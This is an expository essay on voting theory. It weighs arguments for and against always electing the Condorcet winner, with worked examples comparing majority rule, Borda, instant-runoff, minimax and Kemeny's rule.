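With three candidates, the argument also depends on how much voters value getting their second choice. Let a voter's satisfaction be 1 if their first choice wins, 0 if their last choice wins and *u* if their second choice wins. In the 100-voter election, total satisfaction is 40 + 13*u* if A wins, 35 + 12*u* if B wins and 25 + 75*u* if C wins. C, the Condorcet winner, gives the highest total if *u* is more than 15/62, or about 0.24, and A does if *u* is less.

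But adding up satisfaction in this way amounts to a points system. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, every points system that gives more for a first place than for a second puts B ahead of A, even though A is the Condorcet winner. So Rae and Taylor's reasoning supports majority rule between two options, but not the Condorcet criterion in general.

A third argument is that majority rule shows people equal respect when they disagree. In *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) lists respect for political equality among the usual defences of majority decisions, along with efficiency and the hope of reaching the best decision, but he doubts that these defences apply to judges. He had earlier argued that majority rule gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's view less. The philosopher Thomas Christiano similarly defends democracy as a way for people who disagree to see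 that they have an equal say.

Mathias Risse, another philosopher, has questioned whether arguments of this kind single out majority rule. A group can also treat its members as equals by drawing lots, taking turns or sharing a benefit. If the same 60 people outvote the same 40 on every question, the 40 have an equal vote each time but may reasonably feel that taking turns would show them more respect. This doubt applies even when there are only two options, though it is weaker when the group is choosing someone to fill one office for a fixed term.

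With three candidates, treating voters with equal respect depends on what counts as an equal say. In pairwise voting, every ballot counts once in each contest, while in instant-runoff voting, every ballot that still ranks a remaining candidate counts once in each round. Someone who favours C can argue that electing A gives 40 voters their way over the 60 who prefer C to A. A mandate theorist can answer that voters were not choosing only between A and C, and that 35 of those 60 mainly wanted B. We cannot decide which description to use just by respecting the 60.

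### Vote splitting and compromise

Some defenders of the Condorcet criterion argue for it directly instead of extending the case for majority rule. In *Condorcet Voting* (2025), the election lawyer Edward Foley and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Eric Maskin appeal to the will of the majority, to the value of compromise and to independence.

Under their principle of majority will, the choice of a majority should prevail. They argue that only a rule that elects Condorcet winners always follows this principle, because any other rule will, in some election, elect someone when a majority prefers the Condorcet winner. This is true if "the choice of a majority" means the candidate who wins a majority against each rival. A mandate theorist who wants a single body of voters behind the winner would not agree that electing C in the 100-voter election satisfies the principle, because C's two majorities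 consist largely of different people.

The argument from independence is about vote splitting, which Dasgupta and Maskin define as a case in which one candidate would beat another head to head but loses when a third takes away some of the vote. They suggest that vote splitting helped Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries, where he had less than half the vote in each of his first 17 victories. This is plausible, but the plurality ballots did not record whether a majority in any of those states would have backed a single opponent.

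Foley and Maskin use an invented election to show why splitting the vote should not change the result. Red has 45 percent of first preferences, Blue has 30 and Purple has 25, and everyone who prefers Red or Blue puts Purple second. The same reasoning works in the 100-voter election. If every voter moves B to the bottom of the ballot and leaves A and C in the same order, C has 60 first preferences to A's 40, and any reasonable rule would elect C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and C, so A should not have won the original election either. B had fewer first places and fewer second places than A, so B should not have won, and the winner should have been C.

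The step from the new election back to the original one depends on Arrow's independence condition. Thirty-five voters who put B first in the original election put C first in the new one. Foley and Maskin treat this change as irrelevant because it doesn't affect who prefers C to A. Someone who thinks a high place on the ballot strengthens a candidate's claim to win will say the change matters, because C has gained 35 first-place votes.

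In a note, Foley and Maskin say that the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition but satisfies a weaker version that is "arguably more justifiable". Maskin has shown elsewhere that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker version together with May's conditions and a consistency requirement. A reader who accepts the weaker version therefore has less reason to prefer Condorcet to Borda, although this is not an argument for instant-runoff voting.

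The argument from compromise rests more openly on a political judgment. Foley and Maskin think a compromise candidate is better than either of two opposed extremes. If the candidates can be placed on a line, the median voter theorem ensures that the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, and they hope that electing such candidates would reduce polarisation. The principle is attractive when voters at each end strongly dislike the other side and can accept the candidate in the middle. It is less attractive when they hardly know that candidate. A second-place ranking could reflect either situation. A mandate theorist would also want some sign that enough voters wanted the compromise.

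### The robustness of majority rule

No rule can satisfy all the conditions for every profile, but some rules satisfy them more often than others. The economist Partha Dasgupta and Maskin defended majority rule on this basis in 2008. They used "majority rule" to mean electing the Condorcet winner. Their 2020 paper restates and extends the argument.

Whether majority rule always gives a winner depends on which rankings voters may have. If they may have any ranking, a cycle is possible and majority rule sometimes gives no winner. If all preferences are single-peaked along the same line, a cycle is impossible. In general, majority rule satisfies the conditions whenever the permitted rankings do not include a set that could form a cycle, such as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y.

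Dasgupta and Maskin's main result is that if any other voting rule satisfies the conditions for some set of permitted rankings, majority rule does too. Majority rule also satisfies them for some set where the other rule fails, unless the two rules always elect the same candidates. Plurality, for example, works when voters may have only two rankings, since the more common ranking always supplies the winner. Majority rule works there too, and it also works with single-peaked preferences, where vote splitting can affect plurality.

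The conditions are that the rule never elects a candidate when everyone prefers another, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, almost always produces a clear winner, uses only rankings, and satisfies the dropout condition. Dasgupta and Maskin regard the dropout condition as the least obvious, and it matters most in this dispute. Instant-runoff voting violates it whenever a losing candidate's departure would change the winner, as B's would in the 100-voter election. The theorem shows how robust majority rule is by this standard, which mandate theorists do not accept.

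In 2020 Dasgupta and Maskin added the condition that no group of voters should be able to gain by voting insincerely. They proved that any rule satisfying this and the other conditions for some set of permitted rankings must be majority rule. However, voters might misstate their preferences by submitting rankings outside the permitted set. If their true preferences are single-peaked but some ballots are not, the ballots may contain a cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin deal with this by choosing a winner at random from the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it, the group Nanson had used. With this addition and a slightly modified version of the condition, majority rule again satisfies their requirements whenever voters' true preferences cannot form a cycle.

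Horan, Osborne and Sanver extended May's theorem more directly in 2019. They proved that, in elections with a Condorcet winner, only the rule that elects that candidate satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the dropout condition. As in Grofman's proof, the dropout condition connects two-candidate contests to the larger election, so a mandate theorist can disagree with the result for the same reason.

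Holliday and Pacuit proposed a different extension in 2023, for elections with three candidates. In place of the full dropout condition, they required that a rule limit the effect of spoilers, who change the result without winning. They also required that adding voters who rank a candidate first must not make that candidate lose. Together with May's conditions and some technical ones, these requirements lead to minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest. Their spoiler condition is weaker than the dropout condition, but it still uses pairwise majorities to decide when a spoiler has wrongly changed the result. Minimax elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, however few voters rank that candidate first.

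### Rules for cycles

Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner can disagree with one another only when there isn't one. Foley and Maskin give an example in which 35 percent of voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, 34 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and 31 percent rank them Z, X, Y. Majorities prefer X to Y by 66 to 34, Y to Z by 69 to 31, and Z to X by 65 to 35. Minimax elects X, whose only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Black's rule, proposed in 1958 and analysed by Barberà and Bossert (2025) in *A Characterization of Black’s Voting Rule*, uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, and it elects Y. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, developed one of the newest methods, River, from an idea Heitzig posted to a mailing list in 2004. River considers the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle or its loser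 has already lost an accepted contest. Here it accepts Y over Z and then X over Y, but it rejects Z over X, so X wins. River has the advantage that adding a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same existing candidate cannot change the result, at least if no two majorities are the same size.

### Darlington's three steps

Not all theorists think these methods are the best. In *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017), Richard Darlington of Cornell University cites a 2012 review of 18 prominent voting systems, only eight of which always elect a Condorcet winner. When the economist Jean-François Laslier asked 22 election theorists what they would recommend, the two most popular systems were instant-runoff voting and approval voting, in which voters may approve of as many candidates as they like. Neither always elects the Condorcet winner. Darlington argued in three steps that every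 acceptable system must always elect the Condorcet winner.

Darlington first dismissed five other criteria that conflict with the Condorcet criterion. One is that a voter should never do better by staying at home, and another is the dropout condition. He argued against the dropout condition with the example of a sports league in which three teams play each other nine times. Team A beats B in all nine games, B beats C in all nine, and C beats A by five games to four. A has won 13 games, B nine and C five, so A seems to be the natural champion. But if the league suspends B and ignores its games, C becomes champion by beating A. He concluded that a losing team's games can provide useful evidence about the other teams, and that a losing candidate can do the same for the other candidates.

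He then argues that if majority rule is the only acceptable system for two candidates, the Condorcet criterion follows "almost automatically", because a Condorcet winner wins every two-way race by majority rule.

In the third step, Darlington defended majority rule for two candidates against systems in which voters score the candidates. Suppose that 99 voters score A and B from 0 to 99 and the higher average wins. If 98 voters give A one point more than B, and the last voter gives A zero and B 99, then B wins although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. Darlington thought this plainly unacceptable. A supporter of scoring could reply that the last voter cares far more than the others, but Darlington pointed out that a voter who just wanted B to win would have good reason to give the same scores.

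Darlington made the same point with 99 voters spread along a line from left to right. A is at the centre and B is to one side, and 59 voters are closer to A. If everyone scores the candidates honestly by distance, A has the higher average. But if only six of B's 40 supporters exaggerate, B wins. He also relied on simulations in which majority rule more often picks the best candidate. He took the best candidate to be the most central one, so these simulations are of little use against someone who doubts that the centre should always win.

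The third step is a strong argument for majority rule with two candidates, and a mandate theorist can accept it, since every voter then puts one of the two first. The difficulty is with the second step, because a contest between A and C on a ballot that also includes B is the same as a two-candidate election only if B's presence makes no difference. The dropout condition would supply that premise, as it does in Grofman's proof, but Darlington rejected it in his first step. He could rely instead on the narrower principle that a candidate who wins every two-way race should win the election, but that is the Condorcet criterion itself.

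## Objections to always electing the Condorcet winner, from 1974

Some theorists accept ranked ballots as the right evidence but deny that a candidate who wins every two-way race should always win the election. Some argue that a rival may rank higher across the ballots, or that the winner's majorities may depend on ballots that ought to cancel out. Others argue that under some rules a voter can do better by not voting, or that a majority may hardly care who wins while the minority cares a great deal. None of these objections depends on how few voters rank the winner first, which is the mandate theorist's concern.

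### A rival with better places

In *Paradoxes of voting* (1974), the American mathematician Peter Fishburn examined several voting paradoxes in their most extreme forms. In one, a candidate beats every other candidate head to head but scores lower than one of them under every points system that gives more points for a higher place. Fishburn tested randomly generated sets of voter rankings and concluded that the extreme cases were very unlikely.

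An example often credited to Fishburn, though its origin is uncertain, has five voters and five candidates:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | E | A | B | C |
| 2 | E | A | C | B | D |
| 3 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 4 | D | E | B | C | A |
| 5 | E | B | A | D | C |

D is the Condorcet winner. Voters 1, 3 and 4 prefer D to A, B and E, and voters 1, 4 and 5 prefer D to C, so D wins every contest by 3 to 2. But E's places are better:

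| Candidate | First places | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D and E have equal numbers of first places. E is in the top two on four ballots and D on three. E is never below third, while one voter puts D last. E therefore beats D under any points system that gives more for each higher place, which theorists call positional dominance. The Borda count, for example, gives E 16 points and D 12.

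Someone who saw only the second table would have no reason to choose D, but that table doesn't show which voter gave each place. The three voters who prefer D to E all put D exactly one place higher, while voter 2 puts E four places above D and voter 5 puts E three places above. These gaps may show how much better a voter thinks E is, or only where the voter happens to put A, B and C. Borda and Condorcet disagreed on the same question over the 81 voters.

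This conflict can arise with only three candidates. Brandt and colleagues give an example with 11 voters: four rank the candidates A, B, C; three B, C, A; two B, A, C; and two C, A, B. A beats both rivals by 6 to 5, but B has more first places than A, five to four, and fewer last places, two to three. In their second example, two of five voters rank the candidates A, B, C and one each B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A again beats both rivals, by 3 to 2, but A and B each have two first places, two seconds and one third, so any system that awards points by place gives them the same score. A defender of Condorcet can reply that three of the five voters prefer A to B, and that counting places doesn't take this into account.

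Anyone who counts places also has to decide how many points each place is worth. Fishburn and William Gehrlein proved in 1976 that every points system except Borda's elects the Condorcet loser in some election (cited in Nakamura 2026). This is a good reason to prefer Borda's equally spaced points to other points systems, but not to prefer points systems to majority rule.

Positional dominance does not support instant-runoff voting either. In the five-candidate election, A and B have no first preferences and C has one. When C is eliminated, that ballot passes to D, who beats E by 3 to 2. Instant-runoff voting also elects the Condorcet winner in the 11-voter election and in Condorcet's 81-voter example, where C's 11 ballots give A a final lead of 41 to 40.

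### Cancelling the cycles

Condorcet had used those 81 voters to discredit Borda's method, but in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999), the American mathematician Donald Saari used them against Condorcet's own. He argued that certain groups of ballots amount to a tie and should have no effect on the result.

One such group is a ballot and its exact reverse, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. The other is a cycle of three ballots: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate in the cycle is ranked first, second and third once, so Saari thought it natural to say that these three voters favour nobody.

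Condorcet's profile contains ten of these cycles and one that runs the other way (A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C):

| Ranking | Ballots | In cycles | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 29 | 1 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we remove the cycles, 48 ballots remain. C is last on all of them, and B leads A by 28 to 20. Saari concluded that A's one-vote majority came entirely from ballots that should have cancelled each other out, and that B was the voters' real choice.

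He also gave a more general form of the argument, based on the margins. A leads B by 1 vote, B leads C by 57, and A leads C by 39, so C's lead over A is −39. The leads around the circle add up to 1 + 57 − 39 = 19. If the voters' support for each candidate could be put on a single scale, this sum would be zero, because A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C. Subtracting a third of 19, or 6⅓, from each lead makes the sum zero. B then leads A by 5⅓, A leads C by 45⅓, and B leads C by 50⅔, which is the sum of the other two.

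Saari proved that with three candidates there is exactly one amount to remove, and that the corrected margins give the Borda ranking. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) traces this way of splitting the margins to H. P. Young's work in 1974. It calls the removed part "hidden" cycles, which can change the majority ranking without producing a majority cycle. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) uses the same split for more than three candidates.

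Saari had an explanation for why majority voting goes wrong. Five different sets of three voters would produce the cycle's three majorities of 2 to 1. One is the cycle itself, in which every voter has a consistent ranking. Each of the other four includes at least one voter who irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The pairwise totals alone don't show which set produced them. Saari therefore thought that a pairwise count ignores the fact that real voters have consistent rankings, and in effect responds to irrational voters who don't exist.

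*The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a recent swing towards the Borda count and credits Saari's arguments for it.

In 2001 the philosopher Mathias Risse argued that several voting rules can be equally reasonable in the same situation, and Saari called his claims questionable or wrong. Risse replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003) that Saari's mathematics was sound but his reasoning about it was not. In 2005 Risse discussed the cancelling of cycles in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*.

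Risse accepted that a ballot and its reverse cancel, because the two voters disagree about every pair of candidates. But a cycle is different because two of its three voters prefer A to B, so removing it takes two votes from A and only one from B. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, the 33 whose ballots Saari cancels prefer A to B by 21 to 12, and nobody would suggest ignoring them if C had not stood.

On Risse's account, whether to cancel a cycle depends on what the count is for. If it should measure each candidate's overall standing, the cycle adds nothing, because it treats all three candidates alike. Risse's version of Condorcet's method instead chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. With the 81 voters, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 votes and B, A, C with 169, so every vote in the cycles matters. Risse thought both aims were reasonable and that neither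 side could refute the other without assuming its own aim.

Risse also rejected the argument about irrational voters. The Borda count asks voters for rankings, so he thought its supporters could not object that Condorcet's method may mislead us about voters who have no ranking. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, replied that the Borda count can handle such voters. Borda totals can be calculated by adding up pairwise votes, even for a voter whose preferences run in a circle, and that voter's totals are tied. Saari and Katri Sieberg had used this method in engineering decisions, where cyclic data arise. Saari also doubted that Risse's word "reasonable" had much substance.

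Saari was right that the Borda count applies more widely than Risse had supposed. But this doesn't settle whether the ten voters who ranked the candidates C, A, B should help A against B. A cycle is a tie among three candidates and a 2–1 majority on each pair, and Saari gives no reason to ignore the majority that doesn't already assume an interest in overall standing. Condorcet's defenders, for their part, have to accept that ballots which favour nobody when counted alone can change the winner when added to others. (This also causes difficulties when officials combine separate electorates.)

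Neither side's position does much to support instant-runoff voting. The 100-voter election contains 35 pairs of exact opposites (A, C, B and B, C, A). Cancelling them leaves 30 ballots, 25 of which rank C first. Borda and Condorcet both elect C with or without those pairs, but instant-runoff voting elects A with them and C without them. A defender of A has to argue that opposite ballots carry information, perhaps that 70 people had a favourite other than C. Risse mentions a possible objection to cancelling opposites, but it supports C, because two voters who each rank the other's favourite last may be a reason to elect the candidate both rank second.

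### Doing better by staying at home

In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules that pick a single winner and always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. He proved that under any such rule, if there are at least four candidates, some voter in some election would get a better result by staying at home. Theorists call this the no-show paradox.

The proof considers a case where Y beats X, nobody beats Y by as large a margin, and X still wins. New voters then arrive one at a time, all ranking X first and Y second, until Y leads X by only one vote. They help Y against everyone except X, so Y now beats every other candidate, and the rule must elect Y as the Condorcet winner. One of the new voters must therefore have made their own favourite lose by voting. A rule that avoids the paradox can never elect X in such a case.

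We can apply this to an election with 15 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 3 | A | D | C | B |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | C | A | D |

D beats both B and C by 11 to 4, a margin of seven, and loses only to A, by 10 to 5, a margin of five. Neither B nor C can win, because D beats each of them by more than it loses to A. D cannot win either, because A beats D by five and A's own defeats, both 9 to 6, are by only three. This leaves A as the only possible winner.

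Four more voters arrive and rank the candidates C, A, B, D. C's lead over A grows to seven votes, 13 to 6. This is larger than C's worst defeat, 12 to 7 against B, so A can no longer win. B's five-vote lead over C is larger than B's worst defeat, 11 to 8 against D, so C cannot win either. The rule must elect B or D, although all four new voters prefer A to both and A would have won without them. At least one of them must have got a worse result by voting.

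The argument rules out A in the second election by adding six voters to these 19, for a total of 25, the same number as in Moulin's original proof. Brandt and colleagues report that a 2017 proof by Brandt, Christian Geist and Peters needs only 12 voters, and that no proof can use fewer.

With three candidates, the paradox is avoidable. Moulin showed that minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, avoids it as long as ties are always broken the same way. Brandt and colleagues proved that, if doubling every ballot must leave the result unchanged, the only rules that always elect the Condorcet winner and avoid the paradox are minimax and rules that choose among its tied winners. With three candidates, minimax is the same as Condorcet's own rule of dropping the smallest majority. Nanson's method is one of the rules that choose among minimax's tied winners, but Black's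 rule is not.

A small change to Nanson's method can bring the problem back. Suppose that two voters rank the candidates A, C, B; two rank them B, A, C; and two rank them C, B, A, which gives a complete tie. A seventh voter then ranks them C, A, B. C now has 8 points, A has 7 and B has 6, and the average is 7. Nanson's method removes everyone at or below the average, so C wins. If it removed only candidates below the average, B would go out and A would beat C by 4 to 3, so the seventh vote would move C from a tie to a loss despite ranking C first.

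This failure is worse than the ordinary no-show paradox, in which voting may only help a voter's third choice beat their second. "Positive involvement" requires that an extra voter never make their own first choice lose. Minimax satisfies it with any number of candidates. A new ballot with C on top improves all of C's margins by one vote, and no other candidate's worst margin can improve by more than that, so C cannot fall behind.

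With four or more candidates, minimax can elect a Condorcet loser. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by 20 votes each, and all three beat D by two, minimax elects D. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability* (2026) shows that any resolvable rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and satisfies positive involvement must sometimes elect the Condorcet loser. A rule is resolvable, roughly, if ties are rare and easy to break. A 2024 version of the theorem covered only rules that depend solely on the order of the majorities by size.

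Theorists have other complaints about minimax. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), Markus Schulze notes that a party can exploit it by nominating many similar candidates, and that it may elect the same person when every voter reverses their ballot. He designed his own method to avoid these faults. It always elects the Condorcet winner, never elects the Condorcet loser, and is resolvable, so by the theorem it must violate positive involvement. Even so, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total were using it as of October 2026.

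The no-show paradox may do little harm in practice, partly because it cannot happen if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without the extra voter. Suppose the extra voter changes the Condorcet winner from X to Y. X used to beat Y and no longer does, so the extra voter must prefer Y to X and is better off for having voted. The paradox can therefore happen only when there is no Condorcet winner, or when the election is so close that a few ballots can create or remove one. A voter who wanted to exploit it would have to foresee this and know how everyone else was voting. Brandt and colleagues also cite simulations of three-candidate elections by Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman, in which Black's and Nanson's rules produced most paradoxes less often than other rules.

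Instant-runoff voting doesn't have this protection. In the 100-voter election, it elects A, the last choice of B's 35 supporters. If 11 of them stay home, B has 24 votes and C has 25. B is then eliminated instead of C, B's 24 ballots transfer to C, and C beats A by 49 to 40. By not voting, the 11 get their second choice instead of their last, even though the election has only three candidates and a Condorcet winner.

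Instant-runoff voting does satisfy positive involvement. An extra ballot with the winner on top counts for the winner in every round, so the other candidates are eliminated in the same order as before. Points systems satisfy positive involvement and avoid the no-show paradox altogether, since a ballot never gives more points to a candidate the voter likes less. The paradox is therefore a reason to prefer points systems to Condorcet's criterion, but it also counts against instant-runoff voting.

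### How much the voters care

Suppose that 51 of 100 voters prefer A to B and would each gain one unit of welfare if A won, while the other 49 prefer B and would each gain ten if B won. Electing A would produce 51 units and electing B would produce 490, so a utilitarian, who judges results by total welfare, would elect B.

This objection applies to majority rule even with two candidates, and to any method that counts one preference as one vote, including the last round of an instant runoff. Someone who accepts majority rule between two candidates can use the objection against the Condorcet criterion only if rankings of three or more candidates show something about how strongly voters feel.

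In a passage that Risse quotes, the philosopher Michael Dummett described the Borda count as a rough way to weigh preferences, in which the number of options a voter ranks between two others indicates how much the voter prefers one to the other. He expected the measure to become less crude as the number of options grew. On this view, it is no surprise that a new candidate can change the Borda result, because the voters have supplied more information.

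However, the new information may have little to do with anyone's feelings. Suppose that three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. B's party then nominates a second candidate, C, whom everyone ranks directly below B. The three voters now rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B gets 7 points and A gets 6, so B wins. Nobody feels any differently about A and B, but the two who prefer B now appear to prefer B twice as strongly. Dummett knew about this kind of manipulation and suggested ways to limit it.

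A utilitarian may also have reasons to elect the Condorcet winner. If voters stand along a line and lose welfare in proportion to their distance from the winner, the median voter's position minimizes the total loss. But this depends on how quickly the loss grows. With three voters at 0 on the line, two at 10, and candidates at 0 and 4, a majority prefers the candidate at 0. The voters' distances from that candidate add up to 20, compared with 24 for the candidate at 4. If voters instead lose welfare in proportion to the square of the distance, the totals are 200 and 120, and the candidate at 4 is much better. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, so a utilitarian can't determine whom to elect from the rankings alone.

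Officials could ask voters for more than rankings, but it is hard to know what the answers would mean. Economists can measure the relative strength of one person's preferences. They might offer a voter a choice between getting her second choice for certain and a lottery that gives her first choice with probability *u* and her last choice otherwise. If she is indifferent when *u* is 0.7, she values her second choice at 70 percent of the way from her last choice to her first. This does not measure how much the election matters to her compared with her neighbour, because she would choose the same lotteries if everything at stake mattered to her ten times as much.

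Range voting, in which voters give each candidate a score, does not solve this problem. Its advocates say in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements about voting* that it treats both of Saari's balanced groups as ties, as the Borda count does. But voters have a reason to exaggerate, as in Darlington's examples. If all 100 voters use the whole scale, A wins, as under majority rule. B can win only if the 51 who prefer A do not exaggerate, and an honest voter with a mild preference cannot tell whether the others are honest.

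The choice of rule may also matter less for welfare than these examples suggest. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 voting rules in artificial elections, some based on survey data, and measured how well each rule maximised voters' total utility. Most rules scored very similarly. The authors had to assume that voters' utilities could be compared, so their results don't show how to identify an election in which a minority has far more at stake than the majority.

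Majority rule can also look less harsh over a series of decisions. Miller points out that different majorities usually form on different questions, although people often speak of "the majority" as if it were a fixed group. Somebody who loses on a question they care about may therefore win on others. But Miller also gives an example, with five voters and three issues, in which most voters lose most of the time. Two of the voters are in the majority every time, while each of the other three wins on one issue and loses on two. Losers have even less consolation in an election for a single office, since they may have to wait years for another vote.

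## When the best ranking and the best winner differ, from 1978

Since the 1970s, theorists have shown that ranking the candidates and choosing one of them can require different rules, even if the voters' rankings are the only evidence. Borda and Condorcet disagreed about how to rank candidates, but both assumed that whoever came first in the correct ranking should get the office.

### Combining two electorates

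Suppose two districts vote separately on the same candidates under the same rule, and the same candidate wins in both. If officials combine the ballots and apply that rule again, we would expect that candidate to win. Theorists call this requirement reinforcement, or consistency. To allow for ties, the exact requirement is that if any candidates are among the winners in both districts, those candidates and no others must win the combined election.

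Points systems such as plurality and the Borda count satisfy reinforcement, because a candidate's combined total is the sum of the totals in the two districts. Brandt and colleagues cite a 1975 theorem that the only rules that satisfy reinforcement and treat all voters and all candidates equally are points systems, including those that break ties with further points systems.

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner therefore has to violate reinforcement somewhere. Brandt and colleagues give a short proof, found by Keyvan Kardel, that needs only nine voters. Call the two districts North and South:

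| Ranking | North | South | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

North's six ballots form a balanced cycle, so a rule that treats the candidates equally gives a three-way tie. In South, A wins, beating C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0. A is the only candidate who wins in both districts, so reinforcement requires A to win the combined election. But C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 among the nine voters, so the Condorcet criterion requires C to win. A rule that broke North's tie in favour of B or C would have the same problem, because we could rename the candidates in South to match.

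North's ballots are the kind Saari wanted to cancel. They give no candidate an overall advantage, but four of the six voters prefer C to A, which outweighs A's one-vote lead over C in South.

The conflict can arise without ties. In Foley and Maskin's cyclical example, with 100 voters, minimax elects X even though Z beats X by 65 to 35. Y beats Z by 69 to 31. In a second district, 25 voters rank the candidates X, Z, Y and 20 rank them Z, X, Y, which gives X an outright majority. X wins both elections, but in the combined electorate Z beats X by 85 to 60 and Y by 76 to 69.

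In a 2022 lecture, Moulin asked how few voters could produce the conflict. Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to show that the minimum is eight, and that some versions of minimax avoid the conflict with seven or fewer. If the rule must also treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, five voters are enough to produce it.

Brandt and colleagues find reinforcement especially compelling when one of the districts has a Condorcet winner, as South does, since adding voters who consider A the strongest candidate should not make A lose. A defender of Condorcet can reply that a district's winner is a poor summary of its ballots. North's result does not reveal that most of its voters prefer C to A, and that preference matters a great deal once South's voters have put B out of contention.

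Instant-runoff voting also violates reinforcement. A wins the 100-voter election. A also wins a second district, where 26 voters rank the candidates A, C, B and 24 rank them C, A, B, with a majority of first preferences. When the two are counted together, A has 66 first preferences, C has 49 and B has 35. Officials now eliminate B instead of C, and C beats A by 84 to 66.

### Kemeny's rule

In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), a report that became a journal article in 1978, H. P. Young and A. Levenglick found that the conflict disappears if the rule produces a complete ranking. They applied reinforcement to whole rankings, so if two districts have the same order from top to bottom, the combined electorate must have that order too. If the districts agree about first place but not about the whole order, reinforcement doesn't apply.

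They also used a version of the Condorcet criterion for rankings. If a majority prefers A to B, B must not be ranked immediately above A. A Condorcet winner must therefore come first, because it would beat any candidate ranked immediately above it. If A and B tie and are ranked next to each other, swapping them must give an equally good ranking.

Young and Levenglick proved that only one rule satisfies both conditions and treats the candidates equally. The mathematician John Kemeny had proposed it in 1959. Kemeny's rule considers every possible ranking, counts how many pairwise votes agree with it, and selects the ranking with the highest count. (Risse used this rule as his version of Condorcet's method.) The counts for the nine voters are:

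| Ranking | North | South | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The ranking C, A, B, for example, puts C above A, C above B, and A above B. In North, four voters agree with the first comparison, two with the second and four with the third, for a total of ten.

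Three rankings tie in North, while the ranking A, C, B wins in South. The districts have no winning ranking in common, so reinforcement does not apply, and C, A, B can win the combined count. A ranking with the highest count in both districts would also have the highest count overall, because the last column is the sum of the other two. Kemeny's rule satisfies the Condorcet condition because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only the comparison between them. If B stood immediately above A although a majority preferred A, swapping them would increase the agreement.

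Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement as a way to rank candidates, but violates it when officials use the rule to fill an office by electing the top-ranked candidate. A is at the top of one of North's tied rankings and of South's only ranking, yet C is at the top of the combined ranking.

Kemeny was looking for a consensus among experts. He measured the distance between two rankings, in effect, by the number of pairs on which they disagree. He did not decide whether the best consensus was the median, which minimises the total distance from the experts' rankings, or the mean, which minimises the total squared distance. Young and Levenglick chose the median because the mean does not always put a Condorcet winner first.

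Their theorem is a strong argument for Kemeny's rule when a group needs a ranking. But reinforcement applies less often to rankings than to winners, because there are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten candidates and two districts will rarely agree on the same one. People who have one office to fill may also care much more that two districts chose the same winner than that they disagreed about third place.

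### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest best candidate

Condorcet had a different reason to want a ranking, because he thought majorities were evidence of who was really better. In his 1988 reconstruction, Young called Condorcet's rule a statistically correct way to find the most likely ranking, but denied that a Condorcet winner is always the candidate most likely to be best. Condorcet's own example of an election with 81 voters shows how both can be true.

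Suppose that one of the six possible rankings is the true one and that each was equally likely before the vote. Each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability *p*, which is more than one half. All these judgments are independent, both between voters and between the three pairs on a single ballot. There are 81 × 3 = 243 pairwise votes. If a ranking that agrees with *s* of them is the true one, the probability of exactly these votes is

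*p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(243 − *s*).

Writing *r* for *p*/(1 − *p*), this is proportional to *r*^*s*. Since *r* is greater than 1, the most probable ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes, which is Kemeny's. (Independent judgments could also produce a cyclical ballot, but excluding such ballots does not affect the comparison, because they are equally likely whichever ranking is true.)

The probabilities of the rankings, for two levels of accuracy, are:

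| Ranking | Votes that agree | If *p* is 51% | If *p* is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 170 | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| B, A, C | 169 | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| B, C, A | 130 | 8.7% | under 0.1% |
| A, C, B | 113 | 4.4% | under 0.1% |
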